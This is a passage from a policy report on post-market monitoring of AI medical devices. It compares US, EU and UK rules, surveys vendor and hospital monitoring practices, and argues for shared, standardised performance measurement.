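The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that it neither sets expectations nor addresses whether the agency would need new legal powers. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA received more than 500 comments offering a wide variety of advice.

### The contract with ECRI

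While its guidance remains unfinished, the FDA hopes to collect evidence through its contract with ECRI. ECRI (2026) announced the award on 3 December. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that ECRI will form an advisory group of US hospitals, analyse 12 months of data and publish its findings in independent reports and on public dashboards. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027. If collection starts only then, a full year of data will not be available before March 2028.

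The project could provide comparisons that no single hospital can make, but its reach will be limited because many of the more than 1,600 AI devices the FDA has authorised may be in use at only a few of the participating hospitals. If three hospitals used the same tool and each confirmed five diseased patients a month, they would have 180 cases after a year. A measured sensitivity of 90% would then have a 95% interval from about 85% to 94%. This is enough data to identify a poor tool, but too little to detect a sudden decline within a month or two.

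Hospitals that volunteer may also monitor their tools more carefully than others. Yesil describes the contract as a way to build infrastructure, not as immediate enforcement. The contract does not require vendors to reach any particular level of performance.

### Transparency rules for health records

Another federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), has moved the other way. ONC certifies health record software. Many of these products include predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, and some of the tools fall outside the FDA's rules for devices. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC had required developers of certified software since January 2025 to manage the risks of each predictive tool. Developers also had to give users 31 pieces of information about each tool, including its training data,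 its known risks, its performance, and how they would maintain and monitor it.

ONC finalised the repeal of both requirements on 26 October 2026, in a rule known as HTI-5. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC proposed the repeal because the requirements had not been shown to be clinically useful and because White House policy was to deregulate AI. The final rule still removed the AI disclosures, but it is otherwise much narrower than the proposal. ONC had planned to abolish 34 of its 60 certification criteria (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026) but abolished only 14.

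ONC's rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, with some parts following on 1 January 2027. The old requirements were therefore still formally in force in early December, but developers had little reason to invest in meeting them.

A hospital's purchasing committee could use such information to compare tools, even if ONC may be right that busy doctors rarely read it. The staff who monitor a tool also need to know what performance its developer measured and on which patients. The old rule set no minimum level of performance, but its repeal removes one source of figures that a hospital could have used to set its own.

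### Federal agencies and the White House accord

The US government has stricter rules for its own use of AI. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact and then monitor them for harmful changes in performance. They had until April 2026 to adopt these practices, and must stop using a system that does not comply unless they grant it a waiver.

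Unlike most of the other rules, this memorandum makes the deployer responsible. It covers agencies such as the Veterans Health Administration, whose risk model drifted as fewer veterans fell ill. Agencies must look for such drift, but each agency decides how much is acceptable. An agency that has spent years building a model has an incentive to tolerate more drift, and its own leadership can approve the waiver.

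*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines are part of implementing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026.

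Auditors with access to production traffic could check claims that outsiders now have to take on trust, such as a company's claim to have halved a type of unsafe reply. A review of internal controls alone would show much less, because a company can follow its procedures while its model gets worse. A single audit will also become outdated quickly, as Brundage and colleagues warn.

### The UK's rules and proposals

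New post-market surveillance rules for medical devices took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. They resemble the EU's and cover AI products that count as medical devices. A manufacturer must have a surveillance plan, collect and assess information about its device in use, and write regular reports. The rules do not set a minimum accuracy for AI.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare has proposed going further. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, set up the independent commission in September 2025, and it gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the commission's September 2026 recommendations, which include continuous monitoring of AI devices in real use, stronger enforcement powers for the regulator,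 and a way for the public to look up a device's safety information. The government and the MHRA have yet to respond formally.

The Commission also wants the MHRA to authorise new AI models in stages. Hospitals would first use a model under close supervision, and its maker would get fuller authorisation by showing that it was safe. The value of the supervised stage depends on how many relevant cases it includes. By the rule of three, a model would need to find all of the first 60 cases of a disease to show that it misses no more than 5%. If each hospital saw two cases a month, one hospital would take two and a half years to reach 60, but ten would take three months.

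Monitoring also requires people to do it. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, says the "real test" is whether the National Health Service has enough staff, skills and systems. Her organisation held workshops with 78 members of the public, who made accuracy their top priority and did not want AI to worsen care for any group. Meeting that last condition would require hospitals to collect results for each group, which many do not yet do.

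### Should regulators set the benchmark?

Nearly all of these regimes require someone to have a plan or disclose information, but let the vendor or deployer set the required level of performance. The best reason for this is that uses differ. Suppose a regulator required every tool that detects a certain disease to have at least 90% sensitivity. A rural clinic whose doctors find 60% of cases on their own would have to give up a tool that finds 85%. A specialist hospital could replace its radiologists with a tool less accurate than they are and still comply.

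A fixed number can also become outdated, and regulators are slow to revise their rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful products and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would bear the cost of strict rules, but the risk is real for products ranging from a chatbot that explains test results to a system that orders treatment.

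Because of this flexibility, nobody can compare the results. Suppose tool A flags 800 of 1,000 diseased patients, and its vendor uses radiologists' reports as ground truth. The radiologists wrongly dismiss 80 of the correct flags and find 40 of the 200 cases that the tool missed, so their reports record 760 diseased patients, of whom the tool flagged 720. The vendor therefore reports a sensitivity of 95%. Tool B flags 880 of 1,000 diseased patients, and its vendor uses biopsies and later diagnoses, which reveal all the cases, so it reports 88%. A hospital that trusted these figures would buy tool A, even though it misses 80 more of every 1,000 diseased patients than tool B does.

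If vendors also choose their own thresholds, a regulator may know that every vendor is within its limits but not whether those limits protect patients. A vendor that measures its tool carefully and sets a strict threshold will also report more failures than a careless competitor, which puts it at a disadvantage for the rigour that regulators want.

Regulators could remove much of this problem by standardising how vendors measure performance while allowing the required level to vary. For each common use, they could define the disease, the source of the right answer, the minimum number of cases and the patient groups to report separately. Such details matter a lot, because the measured performance of Epic's model depended on the definition of sepsis. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act already requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy.

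For some narrow uses, regulators could also set a minimum. The EU already does so for certain laboratory tests before they go on sale. For example, Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107 requires HIV screening tests to have a specificity of at least 99.5% among blood donors. This works because laboratories use the tests for the same purpose and can check them on samples of known status. Diabetic eye screening comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, since programmes photograph the same part of the eye and ask the same question. A single minimum would mean little for a chatbot that answers any medical question, because it doesn't meet them.

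### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who must monitor | What they must measure | Benchmark | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Vendors of high-risk AI | Performance and continued compliance throughout the system's life | "Appropriate" accuracy; the vendor declares the level | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028; guidance due by 2 September 2027 |
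| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk AI | Operation, following the vendor's instructions | None | Same start dates |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturers | Safety, performance, and the balance of benefit and risk | Manufacturer sets thresholds | In force |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Signatories with the most capable models | Signs of systemic risk | Each company sets its own criteria | Voluntary; the Commission can enforce the underlying duties |
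| FDA lifecycle guidance | Vendors of AI devices | Performance and drift | None | Draft since January 2025 |
| FDA change control plans | Vendors that choose to have one | Results of agreed tests for each change | Vendor proposes, FDA reviews | Final guidance, reissued in August 2025 |
| FDA request for comment | Nobody | Nothing | None | Closed on 1 December 2025 |
| FDA paper on generative AI devices | Undecided | Possibly repeated benchmark tests, sampled outputs and drift | None | Discussion only; comments closed on 19 October 2026 |
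| FDA contract with ECRI | ECRI, with volunteer hospitals | Performance of AI devices in use | None | Recruiting hospitals until March 2027 |
| US health-record transparency rules | Software developers, who must disclose their monitoring plans | No required measurement in use; disclosure of known performance | None | Repeal final; takes effect from 27 December 2026 |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Harmful changes in high-impact AI | Each agency decides | Deadline to comply passed in April 2026 |
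| White House accord | Six companies, with outside auditors | Internal controls; standards still to come | None yet | Voluntary; teams and auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| UK surveillance rules | Manufacturers of medical devices | Safety and performance in use | No minimum accuracy for AI | In force in Great Britain since 16 June 2025 |
| UK National Commission | Undecided | Continuous real-world performance, under its proposals | None in force | Awaiting a government response |

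## What vendors and deployers do

Most of these rules let vendors and hospitals decide how closely to monitor an AI system. Vendors rarely publish their monitoring results, so researchers have mostly studied the summaries the FDA publishes when it authorises a product. National surveys cover whether hospitals check their tools, but not how well they check them.

### Where the 9% figure comes from

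Articles on medical AI often state that only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after deployment. Dolin and colleagues make this claim, and *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of AI for heart ultrasound, cites them for the figure. It matches a count by Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, which covered the FDA's public documents on 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. They found a "prospective study for post-market surveillance" for 62 devices (9.0%), which normally means a study that follows a device's performance in new patients after sale.

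A vendor could plan to log complaints and retest its model every year, but without such a study its document would not count towards the 9%. A study that ended after 200 patients would count, even if nobody checked the device again.

The documents also contain little about what happens after sale. For most devices, the FDA's rules on these summaries do not require any description of later monitoring. If vendors monitored 300 of the 692 devices (43%) but mentioned a study for only 62, the count would still be 9%. The figure therefore shows only how rarely public documents describe a surveillance study, and the share of vendors that monitor their products is unknown.

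Newer documents are not much more informative. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) compares 519 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 with the six principles of FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy medical AI. Only 43 summaries (8.3%) contained evidence of traceability, the principle that covers documenting and monitoring a tool throughout its life. No summary had evidence for all six principles, and 128 had no evidence for any of them.

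### What FDA summaries leave out

To compare its tool's accuracy with the accuracy reported at authorisation, a hospital needs the reported figure, and the obvious place to look is the FDA's summary. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined what the summaries of 691 devices contained.

| Information | Devices whose summary reported it |
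|---|---|
| Sample size | 323 (46.7%) |
| Results of a safety assessment | 195 (28.2%) |
| Sensitivity | 166 (24.0%) |
| Specificity | 152 (22.0%) |
| Performance by any patient group | 60 (8.7%) |
| Demographic make-up of the people studied | 31 (4.5%) |
| Performance by race or ethnicity | 17 (2.5%) |
| Patient outcomes, such as survival | 3 (0.4%) |

Some of these devices, such as PET/CT scanners with AI features, do not make a diagnosis and have no sensitivity to report, so the share among diagnostic tools must be higher than 24%. Even so, many hospitals will find no public figure to compare their results with. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 people. If half of those people had the disease and the tool flagged 90% of that half, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 84% to 94%.

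Only 2.5% of summaries from before 2021 reported results by patient group, compared with 19.3% of later ones. In 2021, the FDA recommended more transparency and closer attention to bias, which may explain part of the rise. But the share that reported a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

### How few devices have trials

Sensitivity measures how well a tool detects disease, not whether patients live longer or recover better because of it. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for evidence on every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results, twelve had led to a peer-reviewed publication, and three had mainly measured patient outcomes. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices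 but only three of the trials.

These numbers are probably too low, because the researchers found the trials through links on the FDA's own pages and would have missed any registered trial that those pages did not link to. The twelve publications also include only those that came from the 34 trials. Lin and colleagues searched by product and company name and found peer-reviewed research on 272 of their 691 devices, or 39%.

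A lack of published trials also doesn't prove a lack of monitoring. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the FDA has monitoring channels that are not public. But the missing trials do affect what a stable result means. If nobody has tested whether a tool helps patients, a hospital that finds the tool's sensitivity unchanged since launch knows only that the tool is no more or less useful than it was then.

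*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examines AI systems from many fields after a publicised incident. It found no evidence of the kind of monitoring described in Article 72 of the EU AI Act in 77.1% of incidents. It found evidence of continuous monitoring in only 9.4%, although the system was recalled, suspended or removed in 57.5%. The article calls the missing evidence non-compliance, which is misleading because the Article 72 duties did not yet apply. Systems that cause public incidents are also not typical, and a company may monitor a product without publishing evidence of it.

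### What hospitals report

The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals about their technology every year. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* summarises an analysis of the 2023 survey by Nong and colleagues (2025). About 65% of the hospitals used AI or other predictive models. Of these, 61% had used their own data to evaluate their models for accuracy, and 44% had used it to evaluate them for bias.

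The most recent federal figures on such checks come from the 2024 survey. ONC reports one figure that counts only hospitals that check most of their models and another that also counts hospitals that check some, and the two differ widely.

| Check on the hospital's own data | At least some models | Most or all models | Most or all: hospitals in a system | Most or all: independent hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
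| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 76% | 41% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 62% | 31% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 62% | 38% |

Only about 3% of hospitals said they monitored none of their models, but another 18% answered "don't know" to the question on monitoring. Systematic monitoring seems unlikely at a hospital where the person who knows most about its technology cannot say whether anyone monitors its models.

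*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey but included more hospitals, some of whose models are not connected to their health records. It found that 53% of hospitals monitored most or all of their models, and that 33% did none of the three checks on most of them. Among hospitals that did only one of the checks, 61% already used generative AI, compared with 40% of those that did all three.

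The survey probably makes practice look better than it is. Only about half of the hospitals replied, and nobody verified their answers. A hospital that tested a model once, a month after launch, could truthfully report "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". The survey does not cover how often hospitals repeat the test, how many confirmed cases they use or what result would make them act. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, claims that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated. That could be true even though 79% of hospitals report some monitoring, but no national data show whether it is.

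Resources make a large difference to monitoring. Hospitals that belong to a system can share data specialists, and they are much more likely than independent hospitals to monitor most of their models. Among critical access hospitals, which are very small and far from the next hospital, 47% do. However, only 37% of independent hospitals use predictive AI at all, compared with 86% of those in a system. Together, the figures imply that about 33% of hospitals in a system use it without reporting that they monitor most of their models, compared with about 23% of independent hospitals, so more of this use is currently in larger organisations.

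That may change as AI spreads. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025 and that 55% used it to help interpret medical images. After adjustment for other differences, adoption was about 11 percentage points higher among the most profitable fifth of hospitals than among the rest. The article gives no figures on local checks. The 2024 questions were about models that display their results in the health record, so they may also have missed many tools for interpreting scans.

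### A hospital system that monitors its own models

The PACS-AI platform, described by Kadoury and colleagues, shows what closer monitoring involves. About once a minute, the software checks the hospital's image archive for new scans. It uses the information stored with each scan to choose which models should read it, then runs them on the hospital's own computers. Doctors see the results in the program they use to view the images.

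For every result, the platform records the input, the output, the time, the model version and what the doctor did. A doctor can approve or reject the result, and rejecting it opens a short list of possible reasons. Each model runs silently on live scans before its results appear on a doctor's screen. Each model must also have a label that states its intended use, its performance overall and by patient group, and its known failures.

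At the Montreal Heart Institute, three models read angiograms, which are X-ray films of the heart's arteries. Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the platform sent them 607 jobs, and they completed 515. All 92 failures occurred because the files contained no images of the type the models need. A hospital that measured only accuracy would overlook such failures because they produce no results to check.

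Doctors submitted 638 ratings of the institute's models in 13 weeks, and 78% were positive. Of the 140 negative ratings, 41 reported a missed finding that mattered to the patient's care and 33 disputed a measurement. Most of the others concerned unclear text, the wrong images or side of the body, or slow results. The team can use these reasons to decide what to fix, but the 78% is not an accuracy rate. The ratings covered only 15% of the reports, and Kadoury and colleagues warn that doctors review doubtful cases more often than ordinary ones. A doctor who overlooks the same finding as the model will also approve its result.

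The researchers needed a separate study to measure accuracy. They compared the results of CathEF, a model that estimates how well the heart's main chamber pumps, with heart ultrasound in 207 patients at two hospitals. The area under the curve was 0.84 for reduced pumping and 0.90 for more severe cases. The ultrasound had to take place within seven days, and the model appeared less accurate when the ultrasound came more than two days later. The heart's function may have changed by then, so some of the apparent errors may come from the ground truth rather than the model.

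Much of the work was technical rather than medical. Each hospital needed its own connection to its archive and graphics processors with at least 48 gigabytes of memory. The same model could also give different results with different versions of a common software library. The team now supplies ten test scans with each model so that hospitals can check that they get the expected results. This should reveal a broken installation but could miss a subtler fault. A fault that changed one result in ten would still pass all ten tests about 35% of the time.

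Four of the six hospitals mainly use the platform on stored scans and have no usage data yet. The Montreal team also helped to develop the models it monitors, an advantage few others share. A hospital that buys a closed commercial product can copy the record-keeping but usually cannot inspect or correct the model.

### Why monitoring is hard to organise

A vendor needs patients' diagnoses from the hospital, and the hospital needs information about the model from the vendor. The hospital may not hear about a software update until after the tool's behaviour has changed.

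A contract could require the vendor to supply the tool's scores and announce updates, and the hospital to send back its confirmed diagnoses. It could also specify who investigates if sensitivity falls below 85%, and whether the hospital may stop paying during the investigation. If the contract leaves these points out, each side can assume the other is responsible.

Monitoring also takes staff time that is rarely paid for. If a radiologist needs five minutes per scan, a monthly audit of 400 unflagged scans takes about 33 hours. *From Algorithm to Bedside* calls surveillance after sale, checks for unequal performance and recalibration essential but "rarely funded and even more rarely mandated". Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors value a young company largely by whether its product has FDA clearance, and that insurers may cover a cleared device whether or not it has improved patients'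 health. Vendors therefore have more to gain financially from launching new products than from auditing existing ones.

The possibility of bad results also gives vendors and hospitals a reason not to monitor. A vendor that discovers a fall in sensitivity may have to warn customers, repair the product or recall it. A hospital that measures 75% sensitivity in one ethnic group has created a document that an injured patient's lawyer could use. This reason weakens as monitoring becomes normal, because a court could then treat the failure to monitor as negligence.

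Paying for good results would be subject to Goodhart's law, which worried participants in the NIST workshops. Paying for a completed audit, whatever it found, would be safer. The hospital could then cover the radiologist's 33 hours without giving anyone a reason to prefer a favorable result.

### Should vendors have to monitor and publish?

The argument for requiring vendors to monitor their products and publish the results has three premises: products are not as accurate at every site as they were when authorised, deployers cannot monitor them alone, and voluntary incentives are too weak to make vendors help.

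There is good evidence that an AI tool's accuracy sometimes fails to carry over to new settings. At two London screening services, Google's mammography AI would at first have recalled more than twice as many women as the human readers did. Other tools have remained accurate. ARDA, a retinal screening system, referred every audited patient with advanced disease across 45 sites in India. There is a good case for the American Hospital Association's request that the FDA focus on higher-risk devices, because a hospital that audits a reliable, low-risk tool every month spends money it could have used on patients.

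However, nobody can know beforehand which sites will have trouble, and a basic check at installation costs little. Suppose the hospital ran its tool on 100 past scans with confirmed disease and required it to flag at least 85. A tool whose sensitivity had dropped to 75% at this site would fail about 99% of the time, while one whose sensitivity was still 90% would fail only about 4% of the time. The objection therefore justifies reserving continuous monitoring for riskier tools, but not skipping the first check.

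The claim that deployers cannot monitor alone is strongest for small hospitals, which have few cases and, as the American Hospital Association warned the FDA, may lack the money. A vendor could reply that it is no better placed to monitor, since the hospital chooses the scanners, holds the diagnoses and decides what to do with a flag. On this view, a law that held the vendor responsible for the result would punish it for things it does not control. PACS-AI also shows that a large hospital can do a great deal of monitoring by itself.

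This reply is right about the vendor's limits, but it shows only that vendors, like hospitals, cannot monitor alone. It supports requiring hospitals to share their results and vendors to collect and analyse them. It also suggests that vendors should be responsible for the tool's own errors, and hospitals for cases where their radiologists dismiss a correct flag.

Whether voluntary incentives are too weak is harder to judge, because some practice has improved without new legal duties. FDA summaries now report performance by patient group far more often than before 2021. The share of hospitals that checked most or all of their models for bias rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2024. In June 2026, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certificate for responsible use of AI. Its standards include monitoring safety performance, according to HIT Consultant (2026).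 If these trends continued, rigid rules might add little. They could also delay useful products, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned on behalf of industry.

But the improvement started from a very low level, and it has been greatest where a good result is easy to achieve. Hospitals and vendors now say more about whether they perform checks, but the results in everyday use remain mostly private. Voluntary publication also favours companies with good results, such as Waymo. A careful vendor that publishes its results can look worse than a rival that has never measured its own tool, and only a rule covering every vendor would prevent this.

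A duty to publish monitoring results needs a separate justification, because a vendor could monitor properly and report only to the regulator and its customers. Publication lets a hospital compare products before it buys one, but it carries two risks. Published figures may mislead buyers if vendors measure performance differently, and vendors might search less thoroughly for errors if they had to publish every result. Standard measurement methods would reduce the first risk. Regulators could reduce the second by giving vendors a short, fixed period to investigate a suspected fault before publishing.

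On balance, the evidence supports compulsory monitoring for higher-risk tools, but not having vendors do all of it. The case for publishing monitoring results is stronger than the case that vendors fail to monitor, because there is less documentation of how much vendors monitor privately than of the lack of published results.

### Vendor-run, hospital-run and shared monitoring

| | Vendor-run | Hospital-run | Shared |
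|---|---|---|---|
| Knows who had the disease | Only where hospitals share records | Yes, apart from undiagnosed patients and those diagnosed elsewhere | Yes, with the same gaps |
| Can inspect and repair the model | Yes | Usually not | Yes, through the vendor |
| Number of cases | Large if many hospitals take part | Often small | Large if many hospitals take part |
| Reason to hide bad results | Lost sales, recalls | Money already spent, lawsuits | Both, but each side can check the other |
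| Likely blind spot | Hospitals that send no data | Rare errors and small patient groups | A fault at one site that disappears in the total |

Sharing also divides the work. If 20 similar hospitals each audited 33 unflagged scans a month, each would need less than three hours of a radiologist's time instead of 33 hours. Together they would read 660 scans, more than the 400 that one hospital would read alone. The vendor could fund the audits, and an independent registry could choose the scans and calculate the results, so that neither the vendor nor any hospital assessed its own performance.

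A serious failure at one hospital can barely change a pooled figure. If a scanner update cut sensitivity from 90% to 70% at one of 20 hospitals, pooled sensitivity would fall only to 89%. An audit of 33 scans at that hospital would include about one missed case on average, compared with about 0.4 before the update. These numbers are far too small to show the change.

Each hospital would therefore also need a simple local warning sign, such as the number of scans that its tool flags. At 90% sensitivity, the tool flags about 1,800 of the month's 10,000 scans. At 70%, it would flag about 1,600, a drop of more than five standard errors. The hospital would notice this within a month, without any biopsies. It would not yet know the cause, because the number would fall just as far if the share of patients with the disease dropped from 10% to 7.5%. To find the cause, it would need a larger audit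 of its own scans, and its agreement with the vendor should settle in advance who pays for that audit.
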